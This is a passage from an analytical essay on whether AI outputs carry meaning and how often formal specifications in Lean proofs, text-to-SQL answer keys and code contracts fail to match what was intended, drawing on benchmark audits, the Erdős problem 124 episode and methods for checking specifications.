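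Fresco and colleagues connect the circuit to a robot arm, which stays still, moves moderately or moves a lot. The arm moves in the same way whichever function we ascribe to the circuit, so the immediate surroundings don't determine whether it computes "and" or "or". They also doubt that engineers always use everything a device can do. In their view, the circuit's function in its wider environment determines what it computes, and this function needn't involve representation. David Chalmers, by contrast, accepts that some systems perform several computations at once and doesn't consider this a problem. The dispute continues in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which defends the idea that a system's own causal organisation determines what it implements, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which holds that computation depends on an observer's mapping.

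Whether Piccinini is right about the circuit matters less to what an answer means than one might expect. Suppose each input comes from a sensor that sends a high voltage when its door is open and a low one when it is shut. When only one door is open, the output is medium. A guard who asks whether any door is open should read that as "yes", and a guard who asks whether both are open should read it as "no". Even if Piccinini is right, neither guard can use the output without knowing that the sensors are attached to doors, and to which ones.

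### Can an AI system's history give its outputs meaning?

Wires connect the circuit to the doors, but a language model has no such link to most of the things its outputs seem to mention. Externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends on causes and history outside the person who uses them, offers another kind of connection. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example from Mandelkern and Linzen. A student reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false. But it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because her use of the name goes back through the website to people who knew him.

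In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to AI systems and argue that existing theories of meaning focus too much on humans. In their opening example, an AI system gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. They ask what makes this number a statement about her creditworthiness, and look to the system's history rather than to anything it intends. One of their principles is that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a body of information it received in training.

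This principle allows for error, as any theory of meaning must. If engineers had trained a warning system on the radar traces of many missiles, its signal would denote missiles, and an alarm triggered by the rising moon would be false. If a signal instead denoted whatever caused it on a given night, the alarm at Thule would have denoted the moon and been accurate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the principle. They hold that outputs have meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, and that language models lack these intentions. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Even borrowing a name requires an intention. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, even though the name was originally his. Mandelkern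 and Linzen reply that the intention needed is very slight, roughly to take part in a linguistic community, and that there is no clear argument that a model can't have it, though they admit they have none that it can.

Training history can also pick out the wrong person. If most of the information that a model has stored under "Muhammad" comes from a famous boxer, the principle implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the bank's system receives the customer's record along with his name, and that the record comes from him. That seems right, but it requires considering the source of each input as well as the training.

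Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, less convincingly, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true only where the word enters the model. Later layers change the vector in response to the surrounding words, so "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This undermines the claim that the model cannot separate the two senses, though it doesn't prove that the model means anything by "bat".

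Their more general objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related problem for the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argues that names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data. Even if they do, that doesn't explain what in the model lets the reference guide its behaviour. An externalist needs such an explanation to distinguish a model's output from a mere trace of its training.

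Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a reader supplies the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text, as she might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and agree that people can learn from it. If she asks whether any mammals can fly and the model names the bat, she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant, and she ends up with a true belief.

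Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right about what counts as meaning, but the asker can rely on the model in a way she can't rely on the ant. An ant that happened to trace "bats can fly" could as easily have traced "bats can't fly", whereas the model's reply depends on text by people who knew about bats. That connection makes her pretence useful, so even on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account she has reason to ask where an output comes from.

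### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care to people with complex health needs. In a 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. A high score was supposed to indicate great medical need.

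The developers had trained the system to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs but different health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in health at the threshold would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

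Checking the system against its specification, which was to predict cost, would have found little wrong. The hospital clearly intended to find the sickest patients, but only a comparison of the scores with the patients' health showed that predicting cost was not the same as finding them. This strongly supports Smith's concern with the relation between model and world.

The case gives less support to the idea that an output's causal source determines what it denotes. The training data came from bills, the bills from treatment, and the treatment partly from illness. If the dominant source is spending, the score denoted expected spending and the hospital misread it, but if it is illness, the score denoted medical need and was wrong about many Black patients. Cappelen and Dever's principle doesn't specify how far back in this chain to look for the source. Fresco and colleagues' appeal to function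 has a similar difficulty, because the score's function for its developers was to predict costs and its function for the hospital was to find patients. The world-connection view better explains why a reading of the score is true or false than which reading is its meaning.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer worked together on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, and demanded that the company either show the system was not discriminatory or stop using it.

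The improvement came from changing the specification, but nobody could have known from the specification alone which change to make. The new target is still a stand-in for medical need. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and patients with less access to care are likely to have more undiagnosed conditions.

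## How often formal statements differ from what was meant

Only a comparison with patients' health showed that the hospital's score measured the wrong thing. On the specification view, an output that passes the check already answers the question the formula expresses, without any such comparison. On the other three views, the user can't rely on the output until someone has compared the specification with her question, her intention or the world. Recent studies of mathematics, databases and code have found that specifications are often unfaithful, so this disagreement has practical consequences.

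### Counting faults in Lean

In Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel checks any proof of it. Researchers test AI provers, which output proofs, on competition and textbook problems translated into Lean. A translated statement is too loose if Lean accepts proofs of it that don't solve the original problem, and too strict if a correct solution to the original can't be turned into a proof that Lean accepts.

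*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of formal statements. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 statements in total. In 398 cases the checkers also certified the fault, for example by finding numbers that make the theorem false.

Dividing either figure by 10,318 would not give an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions derive from one collection, miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements sorted into different groups. One statement can also produce several findings, and many findings are harmless. A checker, for instance, flags division by x unless it can establish that x isn't zero, and it may miss a condition that guarantees this. A language model's review of the findings for one collection, ProverBench, reduced them from 427 to 277.

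Half of the certified faults (199 of 398) are axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of solving the problem. That is a serious flaw in a test, but it doesn't show that anyone mistranslated a problem. The checkers also miss statements that are true and provable but express the wrong question, so the real rate of mistranslation could be higher or lower than these counts suggest.

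### Three faulty theorems

In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in the collection CombiBench didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false. People who read the problem in English take "997 points" to mean 997 different ones, and the translator probably did too.

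The same version had a second flaw. It also paired each point with itself, and the midpoint of such a pair is the point itself. Suppose the points are at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 997 along a line. The midpoints of different points are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on up to 996.5, which makes exactly 1,991. The extra pairs add 1 and 997, for a total of 1,993. Repairing only the first flaw would have made the theorem true but slightly weaker than the one in the competition. The corrected version fixes both.

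A missing condition doesn't always matter. In the audit's main example, a textbook exercise about vector spaces, the Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it solves the exercise too. Working out whether a difference between two statements matters is harder than spotting it, and even careful auditors can get it wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, write that the theorem needs the missing condition.

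A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. A problem proposed for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an endlessly repeating word made of the letters a and b, such as "ababab…". If its shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ, the solver must show that at least n finite words occur in it with either letter before them and with either letter after them. An early CombiBench version expressed the condition on N in two lines:

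```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The second line means that no number below N is a period of the word W. In Lean, these numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word and no word can satisfy the condition. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a short proof can pass without mentioning any letters. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because a theorem has no counterexamples if no word satisfies its conditions. Requiring N' to be positive removes the fault.

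Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe a fault that is harder to catch. A theorem about sums of random quantities required each quantity to average zero, given everything known before it. The Lean version treated each quantity as already known at that point. If a known quantity averages zero, it is zero, so the Lean version covered only sums of zeros. A search for contradictory conditions would miss this, because a sequence of zeros satisfies the conditions.

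The third kind of fault comes from Lean's arithmetic. Division in Lean has to return a value for every pair of numbers, so Lean's mathematical library sets 2/0 to 0. The square root of −1 is also 0 in the real numbers. For natural numbers, which can't be negative, 2 − 3 is 0. These conventions are consistent and don't make proofs invalid, but they can change the answer to a question. For example, the equation 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean it has the solution x = 0.

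In one problem from the collection FormalMath, M is the set of numbers a² + 1, and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | b² − 4b + 5 in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

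M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. On paper, N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N, which is what the problem asks the solver to show. In Lean, N is missing both 1 and 2, so N is a proper subset of M. The formal statement looks like an exact copy of the original but reverses the relation between the sets. A defender of the specification view can fairly say that the minus sign means what Lean's semantics assigns to it, just as SQL's rules determine what a blank means, but the translator evidently meant ordinary subtraction.

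Other faults arise because many problems are questions, which must be turned into statements before they can be theorems. In a 1981 Olympiad problem, the task is to find the value of f(4, 1981) for a given function f. The miniF2F version instead requires a proof that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3, which is a useful step towards the value but doesn't answer the original question. Several versions of a 1983 problem include an inequality but leave out the second half of the task, which is to find when the two sides are equal.

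### How corrections changed provers' scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 certified faulty statements by hand and gave two AI provers both versions. The originals were unprovable, so both provers scored 0 out of 20. On the corrected statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. These are small models, and 20 problems are too few to measure their ability, but the test shows that errors in translation caused some of their failures.

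Faults can also raise scores. Some statements in the collection ProofNet were weaker than the original problems, and provers succeeded less often when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them on a corrected version. One collection can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are faithful.

### Mistakes in database answer keys

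Tests of database querying also rely on formalizations. An annotator writes a question in English and an SQL query meant to express it, and the query's result becomes the answer key. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (263 of 498) and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose answer queries were public (76 of 121).

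An AI agent checked each example for errors, running up to 30 rounds of checks on the database, and wrote a report. Two researchers then independently reviewed every example the agent had flagged, and all four members of the team discussed any disagreements. Finally, the team looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases. For BIRD Mini-Dev, they also included 161 faulty examples from an earlier review by another group.

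| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question's logic | The question excludes the end values of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the data | The question is about a post's owner, but the query looks up its editors | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator lacked knowledge of the subject | The notes equate "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
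| The question is ambiguous | Two tables contain a diagnosis, and the question doesn't indicate which to use | 78 | 18 |

Some examples contain several types of error, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76. The most common type involves the data, and someone who compared only the English with the SQL could easily miss it. In one schools database, the `rtype` column distinguishes schools from districts, but its description labels it "unuseful". Five queries about schools left it out, so they could also return districts. This favours the world-connection view, because finding the mistake depended on knowing what the rows stood for.

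These percentages are closer to error rates than the Lean counts are, but they don't measure how many queries are wrong. They include ambiguous questions, for which the annotator's query may express one reasonable reading. The researchers also probably missed some errors, because they didn't review every example that the agent had passed. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence. Experts reviewed a random sample of about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data, checking each one two to four times. They corrected something in 61% of the examples, and the SQL query in 52%. The two research teams overlap, so they may share a strict idea of what counts as an error, but many errors would remain even under a much more lenient standard.

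A wrong query can also return the right result. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The annotator's query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". No recorded lap was long enough to expose the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an invented lap of 11 minutes. Until then, the wrong query and the correct one had returned the same result, just as addition and quaddition give the same answers in every case so far in Kripke's example. Such errors also affect training, because developers often reward a model whenever its query returns the expected result. Zhu and Choi found that these rewards had an average false positive rate of 32.8%.

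To see how the errors affected rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from the larger set to which BIRD Mini-Dev belongs and corrected 48 of them. They then tested 16 systems from the public leaderboard on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh, and the average system moved five places. The ranking on the original version was close to the ranking on the full set, with a correlation of 0.85, but its correlation with the ranking on the corrected version was only 0.32, which for 16 systems could be due to chance.

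CHESS rose partly because the answer key had been wrong. In 12 examples, correcting the key alone changed its mark from wrong to right. In five of these, the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two marks because it had made the same mistake as the annotators. But Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of the questions, so some systems may have improved because the questions were clearer. The experiment shows that the old ranking was unreliable, but the new one is imprecise too, because with only 100 examples, a difference of one or two answers can move a system several places.

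### The source of the 39.5% figure

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had language models write ten contracts for each of 164 short Python exercises. Each contract consisted of a precondition and a postcondition. Of GPT-5's contracts that raised no false alarm on a correct program, only 39.5% also rejected every faulty program in the test, a figure Dai and colleagues cite.

They first ran a verifier for up to 60 seconds to look for an input on which a contract would reject the correct program or accept an invalid input. It found none for 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts. They then tested the contracts against each exercise's faulty programs, typically about 55, using inputs known to expose the faults, and 39.5% passed. The caption of their results table gives this figure as a share of the contracts that passed the first test, as do Dai and colleagues, but a sentence in the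 text gives it as a share of all GPT-5's contracts. The definition in their methods section supports the caption, which would mean that roughly 32% of all the contracts passed both tests (0.811 × 0.395 ≈ 0.32). When the verifier had to find the revealing inputs itself, the 39.5% fell to 29.9%.

One exercise asks for the largest prime factor of a number n that is greater than 1 and not prime. A model that was asked only for a postcondition wrote one requiring that the result divide n and that no smaller number from 2 upwards divide the result. For n = 12, this accepts the right answer, 3, but also 2, because it doesn't require the largest prime factor. It also accepts 1, because there are no smaller numbers to check. Because no precondition excluded n = 1, as the exercise does, the verifier also tried that value and wrongly reported a bug in the correct program. When GPT-5 wrote only postconditions,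 13.0% of them avoided such false alarms.

GPT-5's contracts were therefore more often too loose than too strict. For 83 of the 164 exercises, at least one of its ten contracts passed both tests, but a user without the correct program would still have had to find it among the ten. The figures come from a 2025 model working on short exercises, and they depend on which faulty programs the researchers had collected. A contract that rejected all of those could still accept other faulty programs.

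### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system, Aristotle, had proved problem 124 in Lean on its own.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, that satisfy this condition:

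1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Listing the powers of each number, starting with 1, and merging the lists in order gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from the merged list, using each entry at most once.

It is, because the powers of d that are smaller than an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). When we add these bounds for all the starting numbers, the condition guarantees that the entries before x total at least x − 1. So if the earlier entries can make every number up to their total T, then x is at most T + 1, and including it makes every number up to T + x without a gap.

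Erdős had posed a harder version in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. In that version, the lists start at a higher power, so they contain no 1s, and the starting numbers must have no common factor. The argument fails immediately without the 1s, because nothing before the 3 can make 1 or 2. Two problem collections published under Erdős's name in 1997 left out this restriction, and Aristotle solved the version in those collections.

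In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion of the result opened by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard immediately asked for an expert to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom replied that it correctly formalized a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but that the proof did not seem to address the harder version. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's mathematician Boris Alexeev also believed the statement was faithful to the conjecture as given on the website. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, call it a "misformalization" of what Erdős intended.

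On the specification view, Aristotle answered the question it was given, because the Lean statement has a definite meaning and the kernel accepted the proof. The harder version is a different specification, which anyone could still submit.

On the question-and-context view, "problem 124" referred to two questions, and the context determines which one someone is asking. A visitor who wondered whether the sentence on the website was true got her answer, but a number theorist working from the 1996 paper did not.

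On the intention view, the correct version is the one Erdős had in mind for the 1997 collections. Bloom suggested that he might have meant the harder one and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom considered weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant exactly what he wrote. He died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant.

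The world-connection view is less useful here, because both versions are about the same numbers. But someone who holds it could treat "problem 124" as a name with a history. A student who credits Peano with Gödel's theorem is still talking about Peano. Similarly, someone who repeats a conjecture but forgets a condition may still be talking about the original conjecture. In that case, Aristotle would have proved only a misdescription of it.

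The question-and-context view seems the most useful here because it lets Bloom and the auditors each be right about something. Bloom compared the Lean statement with the wording of the 1997 collections, while the auditors compared it with the problem they believed Erdős intended. Any error rate depends on the same choice, since a faithful translation of a badly worded question counts as an error only when it is compared with what the question's author probably meant.

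### An omitted dimension and an expert's review

Sometimes the people who publish a formalization know that it differs from the original. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts with Lean proofs. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. Qiu and colleagues point out that the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional, and OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the formalization.

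The effect of such an omission depends on how the theorem uses the condition. Removing the restriction to two dimensions makes a theorem about every two-dimensional complex stronger, but it weakens a claim that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists, because a complex of any dimension will then do. Either way, a reader of the notes can tell that the kernel hasn't checked exactly what the manuscript claims, while someone who sees only that Lean accepted the proof can't.

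Qiu and colleagues searched the revision histories of 18 Lean projects for likely mistakes, collected 197 statements, and judged 110 of them unfaithful to their sources. Because the search targeted likely mistakes, this proportion is not an error rate. The most common problem, found in 48 of the 110, was that the formal result applied under different conditions from the original. An AI system made the initial judgments, and a person reviewed the uncertain cases.

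The research organisation Epoch AI relied on an expert, Bloom, to select and check statements for its benchmark of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 50 of the benchmark's 68 Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked that each was faithful to the original problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, 2026, so the wording of these statements already determines which problems people can say AI has solved.

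When a problem wasn't well-posed and allowed several questions, Bloom also had to choose one. He chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. In an earlier project, the answer to part of Problem 741 depended on what Erdős meant by "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved that part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

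Choosing the hardest version makes it less likely that a prover will prove a statement through a loophole in its wording. Checking a translation against its source gives less protection, because the source may be wrong. Bloom had put the easy version of problem 124 on his website without trying to solve it, and an accurate Lean translation of that wording would have passed that check.

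## Whether software can check a specification against what was meant

Bloom could check 68 statements by hand, but language models write specifications much faster than experts can read them. Software can check them fast enough, but it has no access to the intended set, so it has to compare each specification with a stand-in, such as a list of known answers, a second formalization or the wording of the request. A specification can match any of these without matching what the asker meant.

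### Known answers and altered ones

Lahiri proposes scoring a specification with tests, which a team can do before anyone has written the program. Software checks the specification against some inputs paired with their correct outputs. If the specification rejects any of these pairs, it is too strict. The software then replaces the outputs with wrong ones and measures what share the specification rejects. A low share suggests the specification is too loose.

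The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs the software tries. In HumanEval/135, the exercise about the last place where a list drops, the right answer for [6,0,1,2,3] is 1, but the most common faulty formalization also accepts −1. In the first version of Lahiri's method, software altered a whole number by adding or subtracting a random number from 1 to 10, and tried up to five alterations per test. The answer 1 can be altered in 20 ways, and only subtracting 2, which gives −1, reveals the fault. Five different alterations will include that one a quarter of the time. If a longer list makes the right answer 10 or more, no alteration can produce −1, and the faulty specification gets a perfect score.

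Lahiri accepts that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Dai and colleagues get closer to this by collecting wrong outputs from buggy programs. One of their programs searches the list backwards but stops a step too early, so it returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3], which exposes the fault at once. But their method requires an existing correct program, both to derive the buggy ones from and to confirm that their outputs are wrong.

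Tests can also share the specification's mistake. LeetProof, the system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), has a single model write the specification and the test cases. Its alterations are well chosen. Deleting elements from lists, for example, would have exposed the one-way arrow in the specification for common elements. But a model that misreads "remove duplicates" will probably write both for the wrong reading, so the specification will pass every test.

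### Voting among formalizations

Software can compare a specification with others even without tests. A model writes many formalizations of one request, and a solver groups the equivalent ones. A solver is a program that can often prove two formulas equivalent or find a case where they differ. Plurality voting then accepts the largest group.

Dai and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-Flash formalize HumanEval/135 thirty times. In the two formulas below, r is the result, "drop at r" means the number at position r is smaller than the one before it, and "last" means no drop comes later.

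```
8 of 30 (wrong):  r = −1  or  (drop at r, and it is the last)
5 of 30 (right):  (r = −1 and there is no drop)  or  (drop at r, and it is the last)
```

The vote selects the wrong formula. If the other 25 attempts had each been wrong in a different way, the five correct ones would have won, so voting can work even when most formalizations are faulty. It fails when the same mistake keeps recurring, and taking more samples from the same model doesn't fix that.

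Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that accurate models overlapped more than weak ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

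### Translating back into English

Another approach is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and the second compares that description with the request. In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removes the last element instead. The first model writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the second reports the mismatch.

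The first model is not shown the request because a reader who has just seen "remove the front element" tends to read that meaning into the formula. Amster and colleagues tested this by showing the model the request, and the share of faulty specifications the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in one of four proof languages, Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third are faithful statements that they rewrote without changing the meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing which statements had been edited. The score is the average of the share of faithful statements that a system accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language, and the two-step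 method scored 8.2 to 9.8 points more. About half of that gain came from hints in the prompt about harmless rewrites and common faults, since giving the single model the same hints reduced the difference to between 4.2 and 6.0 points.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the two-step method caught fewer faults than the single model with hints (88.4% against 95.9%), so it is the worse choice there for anyone mainly worried about loose specifications. The advantage may also be temporary, because with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call already scored between 91.4 and 94.8, and a version of the two-step method scored within a point of the single call with hints on every language. Amster and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison on Lean statements, using a different model, in which translating back did clearly worse than a direct reading.

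Describing a specification in English can hide its faults. In the FormalMath problem about the sets M and N, the Lean version contains b² − 4b + 5, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A model describing that statement would naturally write "b² − 4b + 5", as in the original, so the comparison would not reveal the fault. The description can also reintroduce ambiguity. If the first model describes a specification as "removes duplicates", the description matches the request whichever meaning the formula has.

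Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a step so that a solver can make the comparison. They formalize a rule, translate the formula into English, formalize that English, and use the solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law.

The solver's check can pass even when the first formula misses the user's meaning, because the solver compares that formula only with a second one, which comes from a description of the first formula rather than from the user's request. Suppose the user wants [1,3,4] but the first formula keeps one copy of each number. An accurate description of that formula is "keep one copy of each number", and formalizing the description accurately gives the same formula again, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge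 that both formulas can have the same wrong meaning. They also found that failing the check was a warning sign. When a separate language model compared each original rule with its English description, rules that failed the solver's check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. This is probably because a rule that is hard to translate tends to go wrong at more than one step.

### Two languages with different structures

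Dai and colleagues compare formalizations, as voting does, but try to make it harder for a model to repeat a mistake. They have the model formalize a request in two artificial languages that force it to build the formula differently. They call such languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

The method starts with ten ordinary formalizations of the request, which serve as seeds. An algorithm cuts each seed into pieces in two ways, and each way supplies the vocabulary for one of the two languages. Suppose a seed has the form "if p then q". The first language might get "if p then ___" and "q", and the second "if ___ then ___", "p" and "q". Writing the seed takes two pieces in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't copy the structure of one version when it writes the other.

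A solver chooses the cuts so that every seed can be written in both languages but never with the same structure. The algorithm adds one seed at a time and rechecks the earlier ones, because new pieces can combine in unplanned ways. For example, if the second language also gained "if ___ then q", the seed would take two pieces there as well. The algorithm would then undo that step and try other cuts, but sometimes it finds no suitable pair of languages.

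The model next writes ten specifications in each language. Every piece of vocabulary abbreviates ordinary logic, so the solver can expand the specifications and compare them. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language. For HumanEval/135, both vocabularies contained fragments of the right formula, the model used these fragments in both languages, and the matching pairs were correct.

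Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 tasks from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and on 175 harder tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. They compared it with accepting every formalization, with voting, and with the round trip of Amrollahi and colleagues, and allowed each method 30 responses per task. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in the tests and rejected at least one wrong output from every buggy program. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct.

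| Tasks | Model | Best other method | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6 (voting) | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, no reasoning | 58.8 (voting) | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning | 70.6 (round trip) | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4 (voting) | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, no reasoning | 43.7 (voting) | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning | 57.9 (voting) | 63.9 |

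Dai and colleagues summarize these results as average relative gains of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench across the three settings. GPT-5.4 mini, whose share nearly doubled, raised the LiveCodeBench average a lot, while the gain for Qwen with reasoning was about 10%. Around four in ten accepted specifications still didn't count as correct, some of them only because the solver ran out of time.

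The method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Dai and colleagues defend this caution by pointing out that only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks had a correct specification among the initial formalizations. Voting accepted a specification for 73.3% and 48.8% of tasks, so it must often have accepted a wrong one. The defence is good, since a user can do something about a task marked "unresolved" but won't notice a wrong specification. But the caution also makes the table harder to interpret, because each method's percentage covers only the tasks for which it accepted a specification, and a method that declines hard tasks will look more accurate. A version of voting that declined whenever its largest group was small would be a fairer comparison.

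To test whether the special structure mattered, Dai and colleagues split the seeds at random into two halves and built one language from each. The share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms, so using just any two languages isn't enough. But this variant dropped two requirements at once, that the structures differ and that both languages can express every seed, so the result doesn't show which omission caused the fall.

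A more direct measurement suggests the difference in structure has a modest effect. On HumanEval+, when two formalizations in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% when one came from each of the two special languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The two languages still come from the same seeds, and most of the wrong specifications the method accepted were for tasks where no seed was right.

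### AI reviewers

The simplest check is to show a model the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on this task, using the 197 Lean statements in LeanReviewBench. In a large project, a theorem's meaning can depend on definitions in many other files, so they gave the models those definitions too. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, giving the right verdict in 82.7% of cases. Always answering "unfaithful" would have been right in 55.8%.

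With a short instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol missed about 19% of the unfaithful statements, and 12% of its alarms were false. With a long prompt that took it through the comparison step by step, it missed 7%, but 28% of its alarms were false. A project able to check false alarms might prefer the long prompt despite its lower overall accuracy of 74.6%.

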